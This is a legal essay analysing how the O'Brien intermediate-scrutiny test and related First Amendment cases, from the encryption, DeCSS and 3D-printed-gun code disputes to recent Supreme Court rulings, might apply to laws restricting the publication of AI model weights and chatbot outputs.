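# The O'Brien Test and Restrictions on AI Model Weights and Outputs

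## What is the O'Brien test, and when does it apply?

US courts use the O'Brien test when a law aimed at something other than speech also burdens speech. The test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a protester who burned his draft card. Lawyers and scholars now apply it to the question of whether the US government may stop someone from publishing the weights of an AI model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns inputs into outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. No court appears to have decided whether the government may forbid publishing weights. But judges have applied O'Brien to computer programs, both as source code (the program as people write and read it) and as object code (the translated form that a machine runs), so a court considering weights would probably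 start with the same test.

The First Amendment bars laws that abridge "the freedom of speech", and a challenge under it raises two questions. The first, called coverage, is whether the amendment applies to the activity at all. If it does, the court must then decide whether the restriction is valid, and many restrictions on speech are. Someone who proves that model weights are speech can therefore have a court review the law under the First Amendment, but may still lose.

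How closely a judge examines a law under the First Amendment depends on the kind of law. A content-neutral law, which neither targets speech for its message or subject nor relies on them for its justification, faces intermediate scrutiny. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's description of that standard in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the law survives if it advances important interests unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law that targets speech for its content faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. Such laws almost always fail. A law that restricts only unprotected speech, such as fraud, faces rational-basis review, the most lenient standard, and survives if there is any conceivable rational ground for it. O'Brien is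 a form of intermediate scrutiny, so whether it applies often determines who wins in practice.

A prior restraint is a rule or order that forbids publication in advance or makes it depend on official permission. Courts are especially suspicious of these, and a licensing scheme for releasing model weights would raise a prior-restraint problem in addition to any problem under O'Brien.

### The draft card

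On March 31, 1966, David Paul O'Brien and three companions burned their draft registration certificates on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. Members of the crowd attacked them, and an FBI agent took O'Brien inside. O'Brien told FBI agents he had acted on his beliefs and knew he was breaking federal law. He later told the jury he wanted others to reconsider their positions on the draft and the armed forces.

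The law he broke was new. Congress had long made it a crime to forge or alter a draft card, and in 1965 it added anyone who "knowingly destroys" or "knowingly mutilates" one. A federal district court convicted O'Brien under the amended law. The appeals court then held the amendment unconstitutional. Registrants already had a legal duty to keep their cards on them at all times, it reasoned, so the new crime served no purpose except to single out protesters. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one and reinstated the conviction. (The lone dissenter, Justice Douglas, wanted to hear argument on whether a peacetime draft was lawful at all. He did not address the speech test.)

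Chief Justice Warren's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court would not accept that conduct becomes speech whenever the person doing it means to express an idea. But the decision does not rest on that. Warren assumed that the burning was expressive enough to bring in the First Amendment and asked whether the government could punish it anyway. A court could do the same with weights, and never rule on coverage. When one act combines speech and "nonspeech" elements, he wrote, a law that incidentally limits speech is justified if:

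1. it is within the constitutional power of the government;
2. it furthers an important or substantial governmental interest;
3. that interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression; and
4. the incidental restriction on speech is "no greater than is essential to the furtherance of that interest".

The Court addressed the first part of the test in one paragraph. It said that Congress has the power to raise armies and that a registration system with cards is a reasonable way to use that power.

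O'Brien contested the second point more strongly. He argued that the card was a notice, which a man could throw away once he had read it. Warren answered that the card continued to serve several purposes. It proved that its holder had registered, which spared the authorities from checking and would speed up induction in a crisis. It gave the local draft board's address and the registrant's number, which made correspondence easier, and it reminded him to report a change of address. Destroying cards also made forgery harder to trace. Although registrants already had a duty to carry the card, Congress may protect one interest with two laws. These two also did not overlap completely, because a man who burned somebody else's card would violate only the new law.

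On the third part, Warren pointed out that the amendment covered private as well as public destruction, and that the harm it addressed, a missing card, was the same whatever the burner meant. He contrasted *Stromberg v. California* (1931), in which the Court had struck down a law aimed at a message, a ban on displaying a flag as a sign of opposition to organized government. The fourth part was easily met, because the law prohibited the destruction of cards "and does nothing more", and Warren could think of no narrower way to preserve the cards.

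Justice Harlan joined the opinion but added a reservation that could matter for weights. Even if an incidental restriction passed all four parts of the test, he would still hear a First Amendment claim if it entirely prevented a speaker from reaching a significant audience and the speaker had no other lawful way to reach them. O'Brien could have made his point in many other ways. A developer barred from publishing a model's weights could still write papers about the model, but it is much less clear that a paper substitutes for the weights.

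### Motive

O'Brien also argued that Congress had passed the amendment to silence protest. He had some evidence. In its report, the Senate committee complained of "defiant destruction" of cards by "dissident persons who disapprove of national policy", and the legal scholar Karst writes in his encyclopedia entry *O'Brien, United States v. 391 U.S. 367 (1968)* that the legislative history made the aim clear. The Court held that judges will not strike down an otherwise constitutional statute because of an alleged bad motive. It reasoned that what moves one legislator to make a speech may not be what moves the others to vote, and that Congress could simply pass the same words again after a "wiser" speech. Warren added that both committee reports, read as a whole, showed concern about disruption to the draft.

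This is hard to reconcile with the third part of the test, which seems to concern purpose. It is even harder to reconcile with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), where the majority called the government's purpose "the controlling consideration" in deciding whether a law is content-neutral. The cases are consistent only if "purpose" means the justification that the government offers and the law's terms support, rather than legislators' motives. On that reading, a senator's speech attacking a chatbot's politics would not by itself invalidate a statute on model weights if its text and the government's defense of it concerned biological weapons.

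### How later cases changed the test

The fourth part requires a restriction to be "no greater than is essential," but the Supreme Court does not require it to be the gentlest option available. In *United States v. Albertini* (1985), which concerned a protester who reentered a military base despite an order barring him, the Court held that a neutral rule meets the fourth part so long as it promotes a substantial interest that the government would achieve less effectively without it. Some lower courts read the phrase literally and require that no gentler alternative exist.

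In *Ward*, the U.S. Supreme Court settled that the government does not have to choose the least intrusive means. After years of complaints about loud concerts at a bandshell in Central Park, New York City required every performer to use the city's sound equipment and technician. An appeals court, citing O'Brien, struck the rule down because the city could have set a volume limit, installed a limiting device or, as a last resort, shut off the sound. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the city had to show only that its interest would suffer without the rule and that the rule was not substantially broader than necessary. *Ward* was formally about the time, place and manner of speech, where the government must also leave speakers ample other channels, but the Court treats that standard and O'Brien's as nearly the same. So despite the word "essential" in O'Brien's fourth part, a challenger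 does not win just by thinking of a milder rule.

The Court required more evidence from the government in the two *Turner Broadcasting* cases, which concerned a federal law that made cable operators carry local broadcast stations. Congress had passed the law to preserve free television. In 1994 the Court agreed that the law was content-neutral and that the government's interest was important, but it sent the case back for more evidence. Justice Kennedy's opinion required the government to show that the harms were real, not merely conjectural, and that the law would relieve them directly and materially. In 1997, with a much larger record, the Court upheld the law by five votes to four, deferring to the predictions that Congress had drawn from substantial evidence.

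*Turner* therefore restores some of the strictness that *Ward* removed from the test. It also helps courts detect improper motives, which the Court in *O'Brien* refused to examine directly. In *Paxton*, the Court described intermediate scrutiny as a way to keep legislatures from disguising suppression behind purposes that look legitimate. Missing evidence or a poor fit between a law and its stated purpose is more likely to reveal a pretext than legislators' speeches are.

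### Below the test: laws with no expressive target

Almost every law burdens somebody's speech a little, and the U.S. Supreme Court has refused to review them all under the First Amendment. The leading case is *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986). A sheriff's deputy working undercover at an adult bookstore near Buffalo saw customers having sex there, and men offered him sex for money at least four times. New York law allowed a court to order a building closed for a year if it was used for prostitution. The state's highest court applied O'Brien and found that closing the store failed the fourth part of the test, because an order to stop the sexual activity would have worked as well without stopping the book sales.

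The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that O'Brien was the wrong test because it has "no relevance to a statute directed at imposing sanctions on nonexpressive activity". A prison sentence prevents a thief from giving speeches in the park, but it does not need First Amendment review for that reason. The Court also held that the closure was not comparable to a prior restraint, because the owners could sell the same books elsewhere and the closure did not depend on any judgment about the books.

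Under *Arcara*, First Amendment review still applies in two situations. The first is when conduct with a significant expressive element drew the penalty, as when O'Brien burned his draft card. The second is when a law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as a Minnesota tax on large purchases of paper and ink did when it fell almost entirely on newspapers. To avoid O'Brien in a case about weights, a government would have to argue that releasing them is no more expressive than running a disorderly house, which again raises the question of whether the First Amendment covers their release at all.

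### Above the test: laws that respond to a message

The O'Brien test also doesn't apply when the government's interest depends on what someone communicates. Gregory Lee Johnson burned an American flag during the 1984 Republican convention in Dallas, and Texas prosecuted him for desecrating it in a way he knew would seriously offend others. The physical act was much like O'Brien's. But in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the state's main interest was in preserving the flag as a symbol of national unity, and burning a flag threatens that interest only through the message it sends. The law therefore failed the third part of the test, and the Court applied a much stricter standard and held the conviction unconstitutional. The result would have been different if Texas had prosecuted Johnson for burning the flag under a general ban on outdoor fires.

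*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) extended the point to laws that usually regulate conduct. Federal law forbids "material support" to foreign terrorist organizations, which mostly means things like money and weapons. The challengers wanted to teach such groups how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government asked the Court to apply O'Brien. The Court refused because, in this application, the challengers would have broken the law by giving advice, but it still upheld the law. *Paxton* describes this as the only time a law has triggered and satisfied strict scrutiny in a First Amendment case. It also calls the application unusual because the Court deferred to the executive's view of the national security facts. A government defending limits on model weights would have good reason to cite the case.

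### The two most recent cases

*Paxton* favored the government by expanding the range of laws that receive intermediate rather than strict scrutiny. Texas requires commercial websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of their material is sexual material harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see much of that material, and the law picks out websites by their content, which would ordinarily mean strict scrutiny. But a six-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. The majority reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for minors, and that this power includes requiring proof of age. It held that nobody has a right to avoid the check, so the burden on adults is incidental, and it compared the law directly to the ban on destroying draft cards.

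The comparison is strained because the draft-card law applied regardless of what anyone said, whereas the Texas law's coverage of a website depends on the site's content. Justice Kagan made much the same objection in dissent, arguing that the law covers speech protected for adults and burdens it because of its content (Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*). The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that the Court had used a stricter test on a similar federal law in 2004 and saw signs of a potential shift. Still, the majority's reasoning applies only if the law targets an unprotected activity, and the majority stressed that Texas had imposed an age check rather than a ban. A flat ban on releasing weights would have trouble on both counts.

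Nine months later, in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed what counts as an incidental burden on speech. Colorado forbids licensed counselors to practice "conversion therapy" on minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk, challenged the law as applied to her. The lower courts held that Colorado was regulating treatment, that any effect on speech was incidental, and that rational-basis review was enough. Eight justices disagreed. Justice Gorsuch wrote that it does not matter whether a law mostly addresses conduct and only sometimes reaches speech. A burden is incidental only when the law restricts speech solely because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct, as with offers to sell contraband, or restricts expressive conduct solely for reasons unrelated to its content, as with the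 ban on outdoor fires. Colorado's law fit neither category. It discriminated by viewpoint, because it let Chiles help a client accept a gay identity but not try to change it. Justice Jackson, dissenting, would have treated the restriction as incidental to the regulation of medical care.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, takes *Chiles* to mean that the "labeling game" is over, and that states can no longer call a speech restriction a rule about conduct. That is right about labels, but the doctrine of incidental burdens survives, since the Court restated it and O'Brien fits its second category. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would be a harder case, because strict scrutiny is not always warranted where there is no realistic risk that officials are suppressing ideas. A rule about dangerous technical capabilities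 might be such a law. There was also no doubt that the First Amendment covered Chiles's work, which consists of talking to people. Gorsuch's opinion calls the spoken word perhaps the "quintessential form" of protected speech, but that doesn't help decide whether a file of numbers is speech at all.

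## How have courts applied the test to computer code?

Federal courts first had to decide in the 1990s whether a computer file is speech. At the time, the US government regulated encryption software as a weapon. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, and officials feared that foreign governments would use American programs to hide their messages from US intelligence agencies. The State Department put encryption software on the US Munitions List, so exporting it required a license. Putting a program on the internet could count as exporting it, because people abroad could download it.

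### The encryption cases

In February 1994 an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of encryption programs. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same source code. The department said no, and in June 1995 it rejected his appeal and confirmed that the disk was a "defense article". Karn sued, arguing that the book and the disk did not differ in any way that mattered. The government answered that the book held only information, while the disk held working encryption software.

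In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Richey assumed without much discussion that the code was speech, as Huang recounts in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. Chief Justice Warren had made the same assumption about burning a draft card. Karn had stressed that the disk included programmers' comments, which a computer ignores and only a person would read. Richey then found the export rule content-neutral because the government cared about foreigners using the programs, not about anything the code might teach a reader. He applied O'Brien and upheld the rule.

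Richey's treatment of the test was thin. If the same code was already on sale abroad in a book, the ban on the disk may have achieved little, and under *Turner*, decided two years earlier, courts were supposed to consider how much a restriction achieves. Richey declined to second-guess the President's judgment that the spread of encryption would harm the country. No appeals court ruled on whether he was right, because the President moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department while Karn's appeal was pending, and the appeals court sent the case back.

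As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in an academic paper, in source code and in plain English instructions. The State Department told him that he needed a license to publish any of it. After he sued, the department dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the code and the instructions. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held that the source code was speech and that the licensing rules were invalid. She even suggested that object code was a protected language.

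In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel affirmed 2–1 on narrower grounds. Judge Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) relied on how people in the field used source code. Cryptographers wrote it to state ideas precisely, test them and let other experts check them, much as mathematicians write equations. The panel accepted the government's point that source code also controls a computer, but did not agree that some degree of function takes an expressive text outside the First Amendment. It expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence of how people use object code for expression. Judge Nelson, dissenting, considered encryption source code a tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages, even if academics also shared it to show what they had built.

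The panel did not apply O'Brien, because the export rules were a prior restraint. The U.S. Supreme Court had set out the requirements for a licensing system in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before anyone could show them. The censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time. The court must be able to rule promptly. The censor, not the speaker, must start the lawsuit and prove that the material is unprotected.

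The encryption rules failed this standard. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the panel called boundless discretion. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but there was no deadline after a referral or for internal appeals. Applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal. Because the panel condemned the procedure, the government could have lost even with an excellent reason to control Snuffle. A flat ban with no licensing process, like the ban on destroying draft cards, would not have raised the *Freedman* problem in the same form.

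The slogan "code is speech" usually comes from Bernstein's victory, which is weak authority for it. On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) granted a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so the opinion is not binding. The larger panel never ruled, because the government came to terms with Bernstein and let him post his work. The law professor Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the slogan would overstate the opinion even if it were still good law. He reads the opinion as establishing only that code can also be speech, which leaves open whether a particular rule restricts the expressive side of a particular program.

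The Sixth Circuit went further the next year. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The trial judge ruled against him in July 1998, expressly disagreeing with Patel. Karn's own lawyers at Venable (1998) reported that ruling to the court hearing Karn's case. The Sixth Circuit reversed Junger's loss in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Unlike Fletcher, the judges did not rely on evidence of how anyone used the code.

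The *Junger* court also said that judges should consider source code's ability to make computers do things when they weigh the government's reasons under O'Brien, not when they decide whether the First Amendment applies. National security could outweigh Junger's interest in publishing, but the record did not show that it did. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid, so Junger won only on First Amendment coverage.

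The best objection to *Junger* is still that of the legal scholar Orin Kerr. If source code is speech because it communicates ideas about source code, then everything is speech, since everything communicates ideas about itself. Handing someone a new padlock is the quickest way to explain it, and robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob a bank. Kerr's objection shows that the capacity to inform is not enough to make something speech. It does not show that source code is never speech, and it does little to weaken *Bernstein*, where the panel had evidence of scientists reading and criticizing each other's code.

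### *Corley*, step by step

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the fullest application of intermediate scrutiny to code. Film studios encrypt DVDs so that only licensed players can show them. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, helped write DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs and let people copy the films. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, wrote about DeCSS on the magazine's website and posted its source and object code there. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids offering the public a technology designed mainly to circumvent such protection. Eight studios sued, and the trial judge ordered Corley to take DeCSS down and to stop knowingly linking to other sites that carried it. Corley appealed to the Second Circuit on First Amendment grounds.

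The court in Corley's case first considered whether the First Amendment covers code. As Judge Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) explains, an earlier decision about a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures had identified two ways a programmer might communicate through code. The first is by giving commands to a computer, which are never speech. The second is by sending a message to an ordinary user, which may be speech, but not if the user just follows it mechanically. Corley's case concerned communication with another programmer, who could read the code and learn from it. The court held that the First Amendment covers code that conveys information to such a reader. It applied this to object code as well as source code, because a few skilled people can read object code too.

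Corley wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, arguing that the law banned DeCSS for its content. The court answered that DeCSS has a speech element, which is what it tells a programmer, and a nonspeech element, which is what it makes a computer do. It compared the nonspeech element to a skeleton key. A recipe has no effect until a cook reads it, understands it and decides to act, but a person who understands nothing about DeCSS can run it with a click. The court thought this brief human action did not make the program any less functional. The DMCA applied to DeCSS only because the program could unscramble DVDs, and would have applied equally if the code had taught its readers nothing. The court therefore treated the law as content-neutral and the burden on Corley's speech as incidental.

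The court found that the government has a substantial interest in preventing unauthorized access to copyrighted films, and that this interest is unrelated to suppressing ideas. The order stopped Corley from sharing the informative part of DeCSS along with the harmful part, but he could not suggest any way to separate them, and under *Ward* the government did not need to choose the least restrictive rule available. The court upheld the order against posting and, on similar reasoning, the order against linking, since a link both shows a reader where a program is and retrieves it.

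*Corley* is a closer model than *Bernstein* or *Junger* for a dispute over publishing a dangerous file. It dealt with object code and with publication to the whole world by someone who wanted to inform the public, and the court could address the O'Brien questions without also having to consider a licensing scheme. It also shows that First Amendment coverage may provide little protection, since Corley won every argument about whether code is speech and still had to take the program down. The difficult part of his case was the claim that the program's expression and function could not be separated, which the court held against him. One could argue instead that a law should have to meet a higher standard if it cannot regulate a text's function without banning the text.

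Other courts have reasoned similarly in cases under the DMCA. *United States v. Elcom Ltd.* was a prosecution over software that removed restrictions from electronic books. Huang reports that the trial judge called software "speech at some level" and object code one more translation of it. The judge still refused to dismiss the charges. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), a cryptographer writing a book on security research and an inventor who wanted to sell a video device challenged the DMCA. The government conceded that the First Amendment covers writing and sharing code, but the D.C. Circuit declined to block the law while the suit continued. Much as the Second Circuit had, it reasoned that the DMCA targets what code does, and it found that the law would probably survive intermediate scrutiny.

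### Gun files and the Third Circuit

Since 2013 the main legal disputes over code have concerned guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, designed a plastic pistol called the Liberator that anyone with a 3D printer could make, and put the files online. Within days the State Department told the company to take them down under the arms-export rules it had used against Karn and Bernstein. By then people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times.

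The company sued in 2015, arguing that the files were speech and the rules a prior restraint. The trial court denied a preliminary injunction against the rules. The Fifth Circuit affirmed without deciding whether the First Amendment claim was sound, because it thought the public interest in national security was reason enough to deny the injunction. One judge dissented, citing *Corley* for the view that the files were speech. In July 2018, after three years of litigation that had produced no ruling on whether a gun file is speech, the State Department abruptly settled and agreed to let the company publish. Several states then sued to block publication.

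New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing its files for 3D-printing guns to the state's residents. In November 2018, the legislature made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law. They allege that the state wrote it to silence them, and that the attorney general said at the signing ceremony, "we will come after you". Under O'Brien, however, a legislature's motive does not by itself invalidate a law.

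On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled unanimously for New Jersey. Krause agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that courts may not presume that it does. A challenger must show that the particular use of code burdened by the law communicates ideas. The amendment does not cover code that only performs a function and has no expressive purpose or use. Krause reasoned that otherwise a ban on spreading ransomware would need First Amendment justification. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to music because a score has no purely functional use, and preferred a comparison to aeronautical charts. Although a chart is full of information, courts treat it as a technical product like a compass because pilots rely on it rather than reflect on its content.

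In the Third Circuit, whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code now depends on its technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what, if anything, it communicates. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint included almost none of these facts. It listed file types without explaining what most of them did, and some of the files were plain text about firearms statutes, which New Jersey's law does not restrict. The trial judge had invited the company to add the missing facts, but it declined, apparently preferring to argue that all code is speech. The Third Circuit therefore did not apply O'Brien or any other test, or decide whether files for printing a gun are speech.

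The company has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. In the company's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) argue that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when the function of code matters. In the Sixth Circuit, function bears on whether a restriction is justified, while in the Third it can end the case before the government has to justify anything. They are right that this difference can decide who wins. They also report that a federal trial court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's factors two weeks after the ruling and denied temporary relief to another challenger. They overstate their case by citing *Green* as part of a consensus, because the government had conceded coverage there.

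The disagreement is probably narrower than it appears in the petition. Bernstein could have met Krause's test easily, and Junger, who wrote his programs to teach, probably could have too. The disagreement matters most for files that people run and seldom read. According to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first chose not to respond, then filed its opposition on November 25 after the Court asked for a response. As of early December, the justices had not said whether they would hear the case.

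### What decides these cases

Source code usually gets First Amendment coverage, at least when there is evidence that programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Object code has a weaker claim, which the Second Circuit accepted and the Ninth left open. When a law restricts code because of what it makes a machine do, courts have generally applied O'Brien or a very similar test, and the government did not lose at that stage in any of these cases. The Sixth Circuit came closest to ruling against the government in *Junger*, where it found the record on national security inadequate. Bernstein won because officials had given themselves the power to refuse permission for almost any reason, with no deadline and no judicial review.

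## Are model weights and AI outputs speech?

The encryption and DVD cases concerned files that at least some programmers could read and learn from. A file of model weights, by contrast, holds only numbers, often billions of them, which a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. To answer a prompt, a program converts the prompt to numbers, combines them with the weights and turns the result into words. The First Amendment could cover those words without covering the weights, but much of the argument about the weights depends on whether it covers the words.

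### Why weights might not be speech

Rozenshtein would treat code as speech only when its expressive role outweighs its functional one. He argues that people use weights to make a machine perform inference, which means running the model on an input, and seldom to communicate with each other. To illustrate this, he prints the source code of a toy model alongside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't interpret the weights. He grants that there is no clear line between speech and non-speech but thinks weights are clearly non-speech.

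In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, he and the legal scholars Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield also argue that the training process, not a person, sets a model's weights, and that nobody can read them. Leading experts in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin unpacking one medium-sized model. The three conclude that weights fail the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which asks whether someone meant to convey a particular message and whether viewers would probably understand it.

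That test is a weak basis for the conclusion because it comes from cases about conduct, and the Court asks for less when the medium is already expressive. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), a case about a St. Patrick's Day parade, the Court said that requiring a particular message would exclude even Jackson Pollock's paintings from protection. Weights differ from paintings in that almost nobody looks at them. How people use weights is therefore a better argument against First Amendment coverage than their lack of a message.

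Object code is the closest analogue to weights in the case law, since people also run it and rarely read it. Rozenshtein writes that courts have avoided repeating Judge Patel's suggestion that object code is protected, but this is hard to reconcile with *Corley*, where the Second Circuit extended coverage to it. A government lawyer could still distinguish weights, because an expert can recover some of the programmer's text from object code, while weights contain no programmer's text to recover. In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) go further and deny that models are code or consist of code. If they are right, the court victories of the 1990s give little support for covering weights, and anyone who wants coverage must show that weights are some other kind of speech.

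Interpretability researchers need weights to look inside a model, so a developer might argue that publishing weights informs them as Bernstein's code informed cryptographers. The obvious reply, following Kerr's padlock example, is that a locksmith can learn from taking a lock apart without the lock being speech. Cryptographers wrote source code partly for each other to read, whereas a developer who releases weights gives researchers an object to examine. Still, under the Third Circuit's approach, which considers who is communicating with whom and why, a university group that releases a small model purely for others to study would have a better claim than a company releasing a product.

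### Weights as encoded speech

The lawyer Michel Paradis makes the main argument for First Amendment coverage. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), he distinguishes the algorithms that run an AI system from the weights they run on. Algorithms are instructions, and appeals courts applying O'Brien have given the government considerable room to punish people for spreading instructions on, for example, tax evasion or making illegal drugs. Paradis argues that weights are data, and that in a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, those data represent a huge body of writing that is itself protected speech and whose contents people chose. He concludes that laws aimed at creating or distributing such models should face strict scrutiny, and he would apply O'Brien to regulation of the algorithms.

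Paradis limits his argument to language models. He assumes that a model trained on protein folding gets only whatever protection scientific data get, so his argument would be of little help to the developer of a specialized biological design tool.

He does not think it matters that weights are unreadable, because nobody can read the pits on a CD or the bytes of a digital photograph either. He concedes that training abstracts from its source far more than ordinary compression does, and that weights do not generally convey discrete ideas as a sentence does. But he finds nothing in existing doctrine that makes either fact relevant.

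He is right that unreadability alone cannot settle the question. But the First Amendment protects a CD because of the song somebody recorded on it, whereas a model usually produces text that nobody composed. The comparison therefore supports protecting weights only if the model's outputs are protected too. Rozenshtein accepts a version of this reasoning. He says the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though he thinks the game's object code is not itself speech.

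Paradis also argues that choosing training data is a form of editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms remove and rank posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications, but a majority also explained that compiling other people's posts into a feed can itself be expression. Paradis sees no principled difference between selecting posts and selecting training documents. He points out that a system built on a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different results from one trained on MSNBC. Developers in China remove politically problematic material from their training data to shape what their models express.

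People who open a feed see the posts that the platform selected, but people who download weights do not receive the training documents. Paradis's examples do show that selecting those documents can be expressive, and a law telling developers which news channels to train on would directly restrict that choice. A law against publishing any model that can help design a pathogen would still leave developers free to choose most of their training documents.

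*Moody* is also weaker support than it first appears. Barthold relies heavily on its passage about curation in *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, but acknowledges that the passage was not necessary to the ruling. The majority also left open the question of feeds that respond only to how users behave. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects blocking content but not recommending it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which is scathing about the decision.

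Paradis's distinction between data and instructions also has a practical problem. Two models can run the same algorithm, and one can be harmless while the other writes malware, because they differ only in their weights. Salib, in his own work, calls weights a model's "code" because they supply the rules that determine its outputs. On Paradis's account, the government would get the more lenient test when it regulates the algorithm the two models share, but face strict scrutiny when it regulates the weights that make one of them dangerous. I expect few judges would find that attractive.

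### Data, and the slogan about code

Someone could also argue, without relying on curation, that data are speech. The best authority is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which concerned a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed. Vermont argued that the records were a commodity. The Supreme Court struck the law down and remarked that facts are the "beginning point" for much of the speech that matters most. As a general rule, it treated information as speech, but it did not need to decide whether these records were an exception because Vermont had singled out particular speakers and uses.

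Weights are less like the records in *Sorrell*, which salespeople read and used to decide what to say to doctors. Rozenshtein considers comparing weights to scientific data. He grants that weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of the training data, and that people would learn just as little from reading a seismograph's raw output. But he answers that people mostly use weights to run a model, not as a description of anything. That seems right for most releases, but it makes First Amendment coverage depend on use, so it cannot rule out coverage for a researcher who treats weights as a record of what a model learned.

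The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, still maintains that code is speech. It applied that argument to AI in 2026, after the federal government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and the company temporarily shut them down. EFF argues that restricting access to models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did, but accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules. However, the government had cut off access to models that Anthropic ran on its own computers, and had not stopped anyone from publishing weights. EFF's more relevant claim is that free expression requires access to these tools, which concerns users' rights.

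### Who speaks when a chatbot answers?

The dispute over AI outputs is about whose speech they are. Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, are inclined to think that the First Amendment protects outputs. They reason that a program has no constitutional rights but its creators may, and they put more weight on users' rights to listen and to speak. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, adds that existing exceptions, such as the one for defamation, would still apply.

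In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib considers each possible speaker and rejects them all, starting with developers. A video game can be its designer's speech. The designer of *Papers, Please*, which makes the player a border officer in a totalitarian state, had to work to keep the game on message. The makers of a general chatbot, by contrast, want it to be able to say almost anything, including things its engineers presumably know nothing about, such as the mating habits of the western corn rootworm. Training the chatbot to be civil does not make its answers theirs, just as a mother who teaches her child to be kind does not herself say "I love Aunt Jennifer" when the child does.

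According to Salib, a model's outputs are not the user's speech either. When he asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, it put cream in the dish, which the traditional recipe does not contain, and that mistake was not his. If a user reads an output and then posts it, the post is her speech, but a rule about what a model may generate does not forbid the post. The model has no rights of its own, and Salib argues that a company has only the speech rights of the people who make it up, so it cannot claim protection for words that none of them spoke.

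The haiku is an easy case for Salib. Someone who dictates the points of a letter, has a model draft it and then corrects the draft is much closer to an author with an assistant. Salib would say that the model is then a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker, and that laws burdening such tools get intermediate scrutiny or more lenient review. He denies that outputs are protected speech in themselves, a status that would often bring strict scrutiny, but he does not place them wholly outside the First Amendment.

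Barthold answers that developers do make expressive choices when they select training data, set training goals and build in guardrails (limits on what a model will say). In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, and the public blamed Google, which paused the feature and changed it. Barthold also relies on *Hurley*, where parade organizers who had let in nearly everyone still had a right to exclude one group. Salib thinks a bot that reposts everything except praise for one politician conveys nobody's message.

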